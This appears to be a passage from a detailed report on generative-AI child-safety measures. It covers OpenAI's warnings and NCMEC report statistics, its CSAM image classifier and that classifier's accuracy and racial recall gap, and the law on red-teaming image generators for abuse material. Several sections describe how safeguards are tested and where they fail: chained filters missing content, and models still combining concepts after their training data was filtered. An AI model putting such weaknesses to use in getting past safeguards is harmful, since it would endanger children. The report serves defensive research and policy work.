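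The chatbot's effect is hard to separate from the warning's. Aylo had shown the warning for a year before adding the chatbot. The partners later changed the wording twice, in May and June 2023, and switched the chatbot off from July 6 to August 3, but these changes came too close together for the researchers to measure the effect of each. The chatbot could give only prewritten answers, and about four in five of the people who interacted with it used its buttons instead of typing. After reading a sample of 132 conversations, the researchers called some of them disappointing and recommended a chatbot that responded better to what people typed.

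A warning could be more effective on ChatGPT than on Pornhub. A Pornhub visitor could continue browsing straight away, whereas ChatGPT locks the user out for a day. Many ChatGPT users also have an account linked to an email address or a payment card, which makes a warning about consequences more believable. A general-purpose chatbot is also more useful to most people than any one pornography site, so they may not want to lose access to it.

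Other differences suggest the opposite. Someone who uploads a photograph of a particular child and keeps rewording his request has put in much more effort than someone who types a phrase into a search box, so a message may do less to stop him. On Pornhub, people who saw the warning could turn to legal pornography on the same site, and many seem to have done so. A person locked out of ChatGPT might switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, where nothing would interrupt them. Neither the Pornhub data nor OpenAI's account records would show that move.

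The same researchers also took part in several stages of this work. *Online messages to reduce users' engagement with child sexual abuse material*, by Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, reviewed earlier research for the reThink project and was funded by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. The foundation and Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania later advised OpenAI on its warnings. Such overlap is expected in a small specialist field, and the evaluation's limitations are openly stated, but an evaluation by people who had no part in designing the warnings would be more convincing.

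OpenAI is well placed to run a better study. It could randomly assign users different warning wordings or suspension lengths, then compare how many in each group tried again within three months. Because it can track accounts and not just cookies, it could follow people for longer and with fewer gaps. Every group could still receive a warning, so the study wouldn't require removing that protection.

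### What a reviewer decides

When a classifier flags a conversation, a reviewer first has to decide whether the flag is correct. If it is, the company must decide what to do about the account, whether to report the user, and how urgent the case is. A man who says he will see the girl tomorrow poses a more immediate danger than someone who asked for a picture of an invented child, even if both broke the same rule. In the blueprint, OpenAI asks providers to prioritize cases with the highest risk of ongoing abuse or imminent harm.

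A CyberTipline report is useful if an investigator can act on it without asking follow-up questions. The blueprint organises a report's contents under four headings, which would apply to the invented case as follows.

| | What the blueprint asks for, where available | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Details that identify the suspect, and the victim where appropriate | His account, email address and phone number, and his statement that the girl is a neighbour's daughter |
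| What | The file, the prompt, any hashes, whether AI seems to have been involved, and signs of urgency | The holiday photograph and the full text of his requests |
| Where | Signals of location that the provider may lawfully share | The country and internet address he connected from |
| When | Times of the activity, its detection and the report, and the order of events | The first request, each rewording and the ban |

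Police could use this information to find both the man and the child. If the report contained only the photograph, they would see an ordinary picture of a girl on a beach.

For conversations that suggest grooming or trafficking, the blueprint asks for reports to include enough of the chat to show its meaning, but no unnecessary personal data. A single message such as "don't tell your mum" could be about a birthday present. The surrounding messages would show whether it was, but they might also contain private details about innocent people. If OpenAI later finds evidence of continuing abuse, its staff investigate further and send a supplemental report for priority handling. The company has also announced a tool that helps child-safety police units review long chat logs and build timelines linked to the original messages.

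Reviewers have to look at the material to make these decisions, and repeated exposure can harm them. OpenAI's guide recommends training, support and a well-being programme for reviewers, along with tools that limit unnecessary exposure. It mentions Coop, an open-source review console from the non-profit ROOST, designed with reviewers' wellness in mind. A company can also reduce the burden by using hash matching for known files, which people have already verified, and by raising the threshold at which its classifier flags new ones. But a higher threshold would leave more abuse undiscovered, so protecting reviewers partly conflicts with protecting children. Good software helps with both by sending reviewers fewer innocent pictures for each abusive one.

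### OpenAI's reports to NCMEC

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives its newest figures, for the first half of 2026. An earlier OpenAI child-safety report gives the figures for the same months of 2025, and *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, gives those for 2024.

| January to June | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Content per report |
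|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 0.99 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.00 |

Reports rose by 69% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. They had risen 79-fold the year before, but part of that increase came from a change in how much each report contained. The number of pieces of content, which include requests as well as uploaded files, rose about 23-fold over the same period.

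The increase in reports could reflect more abuse, or it could reflect more users and more OpenAI products in which people could upload or create pictures. The March 2025 image generator may have added to that year's figures, but Sora 2 came out too late to affect them. Better detection would also raise the count, even if users behaved as before. For example, if 1,000 people attempt something each year and a company's software catches 300 of them one year and 600 the next, its reports double. OpenAI's totals don't separate these causes. It would help if the company also published the number of active users and banned accounts, and how many reports came from hash matches, classifiers and people.

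The figure of 126,597 is not a count of offenders either, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or report the same picture each time it turns up in a different account, and the total includes supplemental reports. The figures also omit how many bans OpenAI reversed on appeal, which would give a rough idea of how often it accuses the wrong person.

The blueprint recommends that a person check every report before it is sent. If OpenAI did this in the first half of 2026, its reviewers approved about 700 reports a day. At five minutes each, that would take about 58 hours of work a day, not counting the flags they rejected. A company of OpenAI's size can afford this, but a whole team would see disturbing material every day.

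In its blueprint, OpenAI advises providers to bundle reports by user or incident where feasible, instead of sending one for each file, but it sent slightly more reports than pieces of content in both 2025 and 2026. This doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored its own advice. Some reports may have bundled several files while supplemental reports contained none, and the blueprint came out only in April 2026. If OpenAI has since begun to bundle more, its next report count could fall without any drop in abuse.

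Police don't seem to follow up most of these reports with OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, the company received 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, covering every kind of crime. That is about one request for every 160 reports to NCMEC. One request can concern several users, though, and police may not need to ask OpenAI for more if a report is complete.

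## How well can software recognise new and AI-generated abuse images?

Finding novel CSAM depends mostly on classifiers, and until recently their developers published almost nothing about how well they worked.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a CSAM image classifier for vetted organisations, along with a model card (a document describing how a developer built and tested a model). ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST has an interest in the release because OpenAI launched the classifier inside Coop, ROOST's free review console.

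### What the classifier does

An organisation sends an image to OpenAI's servers and gets back two signals. The first is a score for how likely the image is to be CSAM, and the second indicates whether it may be AI-generated CSAM. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI calls this the first broadly available classifier with a specific signal for AI-generated material. A photograph of real abuse should score high on the first signal and low on the second.

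Hive's *CSAM Detection* explains how a similar classifier, which Hive built with Thorn, scores an image. The software converts the image into an embedding, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that summarises it, and permanently deletes the original. It then uses the embedding to calculate a confidence score for whether the image is CSAM. OpenAI's classifier may differ in the details.

Few developers can lawfully handle CSAM, so some train detection software on proxies such as apparent age. Others train on real CSAM, which Tech Policy Press argues lets a model detect signs of abuse that the proxies miss. Buyers typically can't find out which method a vendor used. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and test its classifier on real material, using access-controlled data from past cases.

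Data from past cases needs careful handling because it contains many copies. More than half of the images providers reported to NCMEC in 2025 were duplicates. If copies of the same picture are in both the training and test data, the classifier can score well by recognising the picture instead of the abuse, and the result will overstate how well it finds new CSAM. OpenAI has a section in the model card on removing duplicates.

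Images from past cases are all ones that somebody found, so testing a classifier on them can't show how well it recognises material unlike anything found before. The AI-generated images among them also come from older generators. A classifier trained on the output of 2024 and 2025 models may do worse on images from a newer one, so OpenAI will have to keep retraining it.

OpenAI intends the classifier to come before human review, not to replace it. According to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), OpenAI said that a score alone can't establish that an image is abusive. Access is free, but ROOST says OpenAI only approves organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

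A company that fails the vetting can't use OpenAI's general moderation model instead. That model checks text and images for many kinds of harmful content, but OpenAI tells developers in its documentation not to send it suspected CSAM.

### Half the flags for the same number of finds

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images people uploaded to ChatGPT. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. The existing tool was probably Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI was using on uploads in 2025.

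OpenAI's estimate is a ratio, so this example uses invented starting numbers to show what it means for reviewers. The old tool flags 1,000 images, of which 100 are CSAM.

| | Existing tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| CSAM among them | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | 900 | 420 |
| Precision | 10% | 19% |

This agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Precision nearly doubles however many of the old tool's flags were correct, because the same number of finds is divided by 520 flags instead of 1,000. The percentage fall in false alarms does depend on that number. If 400 of the old tool's 1,000 flags had been CSAM, false alarms would have dropped from 600 to 120, and precision would have risen from 40% to 77%.

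The saving means reviewers look at fewer strangers' private pictures and reach the real cases sooner. But the classifier doesn't find more abuse at this setting, and the 48% is easy to misread as a gain in detection. OpenAI could use the saving to find more abuse by lowering the threshold until reviewers were again checking 1,000 images, although the estimate doesn't show how much more they would find.

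Even if the new classifier finds as many images as the old one, some of them may be different, in which case running both would find more than either alone. To estimate how much CSAM both tools miss, reviewers would have to check a sample of unflagged uploads, almost all of them innocent.

AiSeek notes that the result may not hold for other services. People upload homework, receipts and holiday pictures to ChatGPT, and a dating app or a children's game would have a different mix. OpenAI therefore had several companies try the classifier before launch, and Newsroom America reports results from three.

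| Who tested it | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video models | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as novel CSAM | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI, which makes AI video software | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to action |
| SafetyKit, which sells moderation software | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of material |

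These results can't be ranked. At fal, the other 28% of high-confidence flags weren't necessarily wrong, since copies of known CSAM wouldn't count as novel. The 72% also excludes flags with lower scores, which are wrong more often. invideo AI's one in four is a poor substitute for precision, because a company may ban a user for something less serious than CSAM or give a first offender only a warning. A tool that flagged every drawing would have scored 100% on SafetyKit's measure, so its 90% is impressive only if the classifier passed most harmless cartoons.

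All three were early partners of OpenAI, and outside measurement is only beginning. ROOST's first scientific fellow, Rebecca Portnoff, is leading its new study of how accurate CSAM detection tools are. In its model card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarks. OpenAI's own measurements show how its classifier compares with Thorn's and Google's only on ChatGPT uploads. Nobody can tell whether it is better on other images until someone publishes results for several classifiers tested on the same set.

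### Why rare material produces so many false flags

ROOST says OpenAI also explains in the card why precision on a test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. The reason is the base rate, or the share of all images that are CSAM, as in the earlier example of a million uploads. A test set needs plenty of CSAM so that there is enough to measure, but real uploads contain hardly any.

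The table below shows results for an imaginary classifier that is better than most real ones. It catches 90% of CSAM and wrongly flags one innocent image in 1,000. In each row, it checks a million images.

| How common CSAM is | CSAM caught | Innocent images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test set) | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
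| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Its developer could truthfully advertise a precision of 99.9%, while a customer scanning ordinary family photographs could correctly report that more than 99 in 100 flags were wrong.

Base rates may explain part of the difference between the partners' results, along with their thresholds and their rules for banning people.

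A company in the fourth row's position can raise the threshold, but it then loses some of the 90 real finds. It can also keep all the flags and have reviewers start with the likeliest cases, working down until they run out of time. Google's Content Safety API, one of the tools that OpenAI recommends to developers, supports this by assigning each image a priority for review. This doesn't improve the classifier, but false alarms at the bottom of the list delay fewer urgent cases.

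According to ROOST, OpenAI hasn't yet tested the classifier on video. This is a serious gap because video accounted for all the growth in the IWF's 2025 count of AI-generated CSAM. A company could run the classifier on individual frames, but sampling a ten-second clip twice a second produces 20 frames, each of which could raise a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless frames and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one frame in about 2% of harmless clips. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but it would still be well above the rate for a single picture.

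### Whose abuse the classifier misses

*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main CSAM signal in the model card caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card.

| CSAM images tagged as | Caught per 100 | Missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
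| Black | 61 | 39 |
| Other groups | 85 to 90 | 10 to 15 |

The classifier therefore missed Black-tagged images about two and a half to four times as often as the others. Nobody reviews a missed image, so it never gets onto a hash list, and every later copy has the same chance of being missed.

The recall of 61.3% is unlikely to be low by chance. A set needs at least 31 images to give that figure, with 19 of them caught. Even with only 31 images, the true recall would probably lie between 44% and 76%, still below the lowest of the other groups. More images would narrow that range.

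The cause of the racial gap is much less clear. NCMEC's past cases may include too few Black children for the classifier to learn from. The Black-tagged images may also differ in other ways. For example, they may include more very young children, and ROOST says the classifier is weaker for that age group too. Age would then explain part of the racial gap. OpenAI could check this by comparing recall across races within each age group.

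The racial tags are estimates. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and "Black" covers a wide range of skin tones. Any random errors in the tags would mix the groups together and make the gap look smaller than it is.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that, if the test images resemble real life, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. They consider this a serious concern about unequal protection. They credit OpenAI for publishing the figure and expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. Other developers don't publish model cards, so nobody can say whether their classifiers do better, but Rodriguez and colleagues think it reasonable to expect similar biases in them. Researchers have found such gaps for years in software that moderates text and filters images.

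Their generous view of OpenAI calls for a little caution, because one of the five, Camille François, works at ROOST, and several had publicly campaigned for model cards like this one. But the argument for rewarding disclosure is good. If the first company to publish such a gap gets only criticism, the next will keep its figures private, and the children its software misses will be no safer. The five also write that greater transparency has led to less racial bias in other areas of image recognition.

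The gap will be hard to fix. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more images of Black children, but it would also cause more false alarms across the whole service. Lowering it only for Black children would require software to guess the race of everyone in every upload, which would introduce its own errors and strike many people as objectionable. Better training data is a more promising remedy, but OpenAI depends on others for it because it can't lawfully collect the images itself. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore treat the gap as a problem for the whole field. They expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently.

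A company that uses the classifier shouldn't clear a picture just because it scores low. If a user has reported the picture, or the account has a history of refused requests, a person should look at it whatever the score.

### Can software tell whether an image is AI-generated?

The blueprint asks providers to label synthetic content as confirmed or highly likely to involve generative AI, suspected, or unknown. When OpenAI published it in April, providers had few tools for choosing between these labels. The classifier's second signal is the obvious tool to use, since it gives providers some evidence when a file has no metadata or watermark.

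None of the results above measures how good that signal is, because the 48%, 72% and 90% figures all concern whether an image is CSAM, not where it came from. ROOST says the card documents performance on both photographic and AI-generated material, but a classifier could recognise abuse in both and still be poor at telling them apart. The difference is visible only in small flaws and statistical traces, and developers of image generators are constantly trying to remove the flaws.

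The base rate of AI-generated images also affects how often a detector's AI label is correct. Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) notes that AI-generated material is still a small share of all CSAM. The next table uses a hypothetical detector that correctly labels 90% of AI-generated images and mislabels 5% of photographs as AI-generated. Each row has 10,000 CSAM images.

| Share that is AI-generated | Correctly labelled AI | Photographs labelled AI | Share of AI labels that are wrong |
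|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 73% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 80% | 7,200 | 100 | 1.4% |

On a service where nearly all CSAM is photographic, most of the images labelled as AI-generated would be photographs of real children, whereas the label would almost always be right on a website that hosts AI art. An investigator who receives reports from both sees the same label, so can't tell from the label alone how likely it is to be right.

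This is a reason to be strict about OpenAI's top category, which combines "confirmed" with "high confidence". A provider can confirm that AI was involved if its own model made the picture, if its records contain the user's prompt, or if the file contains signed data naming the tool. A hash match can also confirm it, since NCMEC offers providers a separate list of hashes for AI-generated CSAM. Once someone has correctly identified an image, every provider can label copies of it without assessing them again. A wrong entry would lead providers to mislabel copies in the same way, so someone has to be able to correct the list.

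A classifier's score is weaker evidence than any of these. Even the highest score probably shouldn't justify a label stronger than "suspected" until OpenAI or someone else has shown how often the classifier is wrong on photographs of real abuse, which is the error rate that matters most for the label.

### What investigators do with the label

The label is meant to save time. OpenAI presented the classifier at a press briefing in Washington, and gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026) describes it as a way to reduce the noise that tiplines and investigators must sort through before acting on credible material. AiSeek adds that the AI signal can help staff decide which images to review first. For example, if a thousand images arrive overnight and nine hundred are computer-generated, police would want to review the other hundred first.

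A provider's label can also affect whether there is a crime to investigate. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated CSAM because no real child appears in it, according to YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026). The judges separately urged the Supreme Court to change the law. Where the ruling applies, a prosecutor in a possession case may have to show that a picture depicts a real child, and a defendant could cite a provider's label as evidence that it doesn't. But a label is poor evidence for either side if the provider chose it in a few seconds to help sort a queue.

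In both uses, the important question is whether a real child is involved, and the label can't be used to tell, because altered photographs of real children also count as AI-generated. If the man in the earlier example had obtained his sexualised picture of the neighbour's daughter, "generative AI confirmed" would have been the correct label, but it would have dangerously misled an officer who took it to mean that no child was at risk.

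Labelling a photograph as AI-generated may leave a child with an abuser whom the police could have found. That is a much more serious mistake than labelling a synthetic image as unknown, which may waste days of police time.

If the police consider overlooking a real child 100 times as bad as one wasted search, they should keep searching unless the chance that the child is real is below about 1%. The chance is higher than that in every row of the last table, including the one where 80% of the material is AI-generated. The factor of 100 is arbitrary, but many people would choose a higher one.

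Police can't investigate everything, so they will use whatever information they have to set priorities, and an imperfect label is better than none. The label should carry less weight than signs of immediate danger, such as a message that mentions meeting the child. When nothing else in the report points to a real victim, a suspected AI label might reasonably move a picture down the queue, but the picture should stay in the queue.

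OpenAI could make the label safer with two additions. Providers could state the evidence for the label, such as a prompt, signed metadata, a hash match or only a classifier's score, so that investigators would know how far to trust it. Providers could also record separately whether the picture seems to show a real child, with "unknown" as the default. In the neighbour's case, the report would then list AI involvement as confirmed and a real child as likely, with the holiday photograph he uploaded as the evidence for both.

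## How can safeguards be tested when the material is illegal?

NCMEC could lawfully help OpenAI test its classifier on abuse images that already existed. It is much harder to test whether an image generator would create new ones, because every failure of the safeguard produces illegal material.

To test whether an image editor's safeguards would stop the man in the earlier example, a red teamer would upload a photograph of a child and make the same request. If the safeguards fail, the red teamer has made CSAM, and US federal law has no exception for people who do so to improve safety.

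To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If the safeguard does fail once in 1,000, those attempts will produce about three illegal images. The same number of attempts against a weaker safeguard, which most needs testing, will produce more.

### How far the ban reaches

In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it is illegal in the US to red team models with CSAM, "even simulated". This is a cautious reading of the law. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, Pfefferkorn (2024) argued that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM, though not faked pornographic images of teenage girls. The August 2026 appeals ruling on possession also supports this view.

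A company would still be unwise to rely on that ruling. It concerned possession, whereas a tester also produces the image, and other courts may disagree with it. The tester can't rule out beforehand that the output will resemble a real child, and the most realistic test of an editing tool starts with a real child's photograph.

This uncertainty discourages some red teaming. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), David Rust-Smith of Thorn says the charity would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. Companies say little about their own testing. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but didn't explain how.

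### OpenAI's proposal

In the blueprint, OpenAI asks states for a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet its conditions. The safe harbour would cover good-faith efforts to detect and report exploitation, preserve evidence, develop protective technology, and carry out safety research and red teaming. OpenAI also asks federal policymakers for clear protections, involving the Justice Department, for "good-faith image-based red teaming". It says a safe harbour should not shield "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct".

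Read literally, the word "unlawful" would cancel the safe harbour for the riskiest tests, because producing CSAM is itself the unlawful conduct that testers need protection for. OpenAI presumably means conduct that is unlawful for some other reason, such as sharing the images. A legislature would have to say so explicitly. It would also have to decide who qualifies as a tester, what records testers must keep and when they must destroy the images, none of which the blueprint covers.

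OpenAI recommends that states punish blocked attempts, which makes the safe harbour more necessary because a tester's blocked prompt can look identical to an offender's. The tester could argue that they never wanted the image, but might have to do so in court. A state that punished blocked attempts without adopting the safe harbour could make testing riskier than it is now.

Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but Mithani notes that this exemption doesn't protect against stricter federal laws. A company whose testing is legal in Arkansas could therefore still be committing a federal crime.

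Pfefferkorn discussed four possible federal solutions with Mithani.

| Federal solution | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Lasts until Congress changes it | Both chambers have to pass it |
| Public letter from the Justice Department | The department did something similar for security researchers in 2022 | The department can withdraw it |
| Executive order | Needs no vote in Congress | A president can revoke it at any time |
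| Private agreement with one company | Can fit that company's tests | Doesn't scale to the whole industry |

Pfefferkorn prefers a short, narrow Act of Congress modeled on the REPORT Act of 2024, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and made companies keep the contents of their CyberTipline reports for a year. A Justice Department letter would be faster, but it wouldn't stop a state from prosecuting, so OpenAI is right to ask for both federal and state protection.

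### What US lawmakers have done

In 2025 OpenAI supported a New York bill called the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act. OpenAI said the bill would protect responsible reporting, cooperation, and work to detect, classify, monitor and mitigate harmful AI-generated content. That description doesn't mention red teaming, although a court might count it as mitigation. The blueprint, published six months later, doesn't mention the bill or point to any state's safe harbour as a model. Even a generous New York law would not remove the legal risk under federal law.

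Two bills in Congress address related problems. The PROACTIV AI Data Act would encourage developers to screen their training data for known CSAM, according to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). The Senate text of the *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, published by GovInfo, would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for the police. This bill suggests that senators will accept a narrow exception for companies that handle the material for a protective purpose. But those companies would store existing images, which is easier to defend than making new ones.

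Pressure for a testing law grew in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated sexualised images of people without their consent. Riana Pfefferkorn called in the *New York Times* for immediate hearings on a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI. According to a summary by Newser, she argued that the Justice Department protected good-faith security researchers only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and that Congress shouldn't wait for a similar disaster with AI.

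No federal safe harbour appears to have followed. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (July 2026), the Tech Coalition, an industry group, was still describing legal limits on what tests can reveal and asking policymakers to help.

### Britain's authorised testers

The UK plans to authorise particular organisations in advance rather than let anyone claim good faith afterwards. It needs some exception because its ban is broader than the American one. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, making, possessing or distributing CSAM is illegal in the UK even if it is AI-generated. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts this with a US ruling.

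In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), the Home Office minister David Hanson wrote that testing was needed because, under the existing law, developers couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked. The government had first planned to allow tests only for CSAM, but it widened the scheme to also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming.

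The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets the Secretary of State create a legal defence for authorised testers. These testers could investigate whether someone has built or adapted a tool to make prohibited material, or test whether an ordinary tool can make it. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, charge fees, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

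The Act leaves the conditions to be set later, and AISI has said that it and the Home Office will design them with experts from industry, child safety, the police and universities. The conditions are meant to prevent leaks, limit the tests and protect researchers' wellbeing. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates.

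The power to create the defence came into force on June 29, 2026, but it gives British testers no protection until the government makes regulations creating the defence, which it doesn't appear to have done. The same Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years, though this offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The government should have the testing defence ready before that offence takes effect, because an authorised charity might need to possess such a tool to study it.

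The scheme is also voluntary, so a careless company can decline to apply even though the Act removes an excuse for not testing. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes a demand for a "mandatory duty" on developers to use the scheme.

### What companies can test lawfully

Without legal protection, companies rely on what AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods". The Tech Coalition recommends testing with lawful proxies and adjacent scenarios, chosen with help from child-safety and legal experts. These tests can reveal a lot, but none of them involves the illegal images themselves.

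The simplest method is to test refusals in text. Federal child pornography law covers images, so a written test carries much less legal risk, although obscenity law can still apply to text. OpenAI's "sexual/minors" scores come from such tests, but they don't measure what an image generator would produce.

A developer can test the filter in front of an image generator by disconnecting the generator and sending abusive requests only to the filter. This measures how many requests the filter would block, with no risk of producing an image. OpenAI could publish such a figure for requests involving minors, though it wouldn't cover the model's own behaviour or the check on finished images.

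Developers can also test related concepts separately, such as whether a model can depict children and whether it can depict nude adults. A model that can do both may be able to combine them. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and an international team have been testing whether removing one concept from the training data prevents such combinations, using the harmless example of a child wearing glasses. Redmiles told Mithani that the model could still produce this image after the team automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as images of children.

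The result is preliminary, but it gives developers reason to be cautious about relying on their filters. If a dataset contains a million pictures of children, removing 94% leaves 60,000. The experiment can't show how well the same model would produce abusive images, which may be easier or harder to combine from what it has learned.

The same problem affects filters. Suppose a service allows adult erotica and blocks an image only if one classifier labels it sexual and another labels it as showing a child. In lawful tests, the first catches 96% of sexual images of adults and the second detects 97% of children in ordinary photographs. If both rates held for CSAM, the pair would catch between 93% and 96% of it, depending on how often both missed the same image. But an age classifier that works on ordinary photographs may do worse on abuse images, and tests on lawful substitutes can't measure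 how much worse.

Organisations authorised to hold CSAM can do some of this testing by running a company's classifier on real material, as NCMEC did for OpenAI. The process is slow. If one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to look at the images. According to Mithani, NCMEC was the only group with federal authorisation to handle the material in 2025, so the whole industry depended on its time and willingness to help. These evaluations measure how well software recognises existing images, not whether a generator would make new ones.

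Testers could also connect the generator directly to a classifier, record the score and discard each image before anyone sees or saves it. This would spare staff from viewing the images and greatly reduce the risk of a leak. But US law forbids producing CSAM as well as keeping it, so deleting the image immediately may not protect the tester from liability.

Discarding the images also means nobody can check the classifier's judgements. If it wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000, a test with 10,000 outputs will produce about ten flags even if the model made nothing illegal. The developer couldn't tell whether the model was safe or had failed a few times. This method would work best for finding frequent failures, such as a new model that produces illegal images on one attempt in ten.

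### Accidents and failure counts

Even a test designed to stay within the law can accidentally produce an illegal image. Companies must report such images to NCMEC, and Tech Coalition advises them to set up a procedure before testing starts. Its standard template for these reports states that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, which should save investigators from looking for a nonexistent offender. The template doesn't give the company immunity, though, and a company that files a report is telling the authorities that it produced the material.

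Tech Coalition also warns against judging companies by the number of failures they find. For example, 500 harmful outputs would be a 50% failure rate in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million. A company may also find more failures because it has started testing more thoroughly. The group represents the companies that would look bad on this measure, but it is right that a raw count would favor those that barely test. Publishing the number of attempts, the methods and the severity of the failures alongside the count would address this.

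### The case against a safe harbour

Some people fear that offenders would pose as safety workers to make CSAM legally. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn would protect only a company's employees and people under contract to it. This would make impersonation harder but exclude independent researchers whom the company doesn't want to hire, and those researchers may be the most willing to publish unfavorable results. The British approach could include them because the government, rather than the developer, would choose the testers.

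Pfefferkorn has also heard people in Congress object that a safe harbour would help big technology companies when lawmakers ought to be punishing them. But a law could let a company produce illegal images in a controlled test and still hold it liable for ignoring the results or releasing an unsafe product. OpenAI's exclusion of negligent and reckless conduct is compatible with such a law, although the blueprint doesn't require anyone to fix the problems that tests reveal.

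A related worry is that the companies that most need to test their models wouldn't do so even if it were legal. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change but doubts that xAI would use the freedom to make its model safer. This is a good argument for making testing compulsory, but a government can't reasonably require a test that would expose the tester to prosecution, so legal protection has to come first.

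The most serious objection is that testing can harm the children in the images. According to the government's factsheet, the IWF found a webpage linking to AI models built to reproduce the likenesses of 128 named abuse victims. Anyone who fully tested one of these models would create new abuse images of a real person, who hasn't agreed to it and may never find out. This would be harmful even if the tester meant well, and a leak would make it much worse.

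Testers can avoid most of this harm when they study general-purpose models. They can upload pictures of invented children instead of real ones, stop once they have enough failures to identify the weakness, and destroy the images after meeting any duty to report or preserve them. If a model was built to depict a particular victim, testers may be able to show its purpose from its name, files or training images, without generating anything. A safe harbour should require testers to use these alternatives whenever doing so would answer their question. This requirement would be easier to enforce if testers needed approval beforehand, as the UK plans, than under a general promise to protect testers who act in good faith.

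## Is the blueprint an industry-wide standard?

No, the blueprint is OpenAI's proposal for what the whole industry should do, and OpenAI doesn't claim it is more than that. No other AI developer signed it, and OpenAI didn't name anyone to check whether companies follow it. The closest thing to a shared standard is a set of principles that OpenAI and nine other companies adopted in April 2024, which are also voluntary.

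### What OpenAI claims for it

When it announced the blueprint, OpenAI wrote that its work with NCMEC and the police had helped show where "stronger, shared standards are needed across the industry". It did not claim in that sentence that the blueprint had met this need.

The blueprint is worded just as cautiously. OpenAI put "Best Practices" in the titles of Priority Areas Two and Three, and most of the recommendations under them set out what providers or systems "should" do. The title for reporting also includes "standards", while the title for safety by design has only "safeguards". This difference fits the contents, because two people checking a CyberTipline report against the blueprint's list of who, what, where and when would mostly agree on what was missing, but would find it much harder to agree on whether a company had added enough "friction".

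In Priority Area One, OpenAI recommends that state legislatures pass laws to punish offenders and protect companies that act in good faith. These laws would be binding, but none would require developers to build safeguards. OpenAI also recommends better reporting, partly because companies can start "without waiting for new laws".

OpenAI's later guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, calls its recommendations "a starting point, not legal advice or a universal standard of care". A standard of care is the level of caution that a court expects from a reasonable person or company, and falling short of it may make them liable for negligence. Without the disclaimer, a lawyer suing a small app company could more easily argue that every item on OpenAI's checklist was a legal minimum. The blueprint has no such disclaimer, so a lawyer might cite it as evidence of what a leading developer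 considered sensible.

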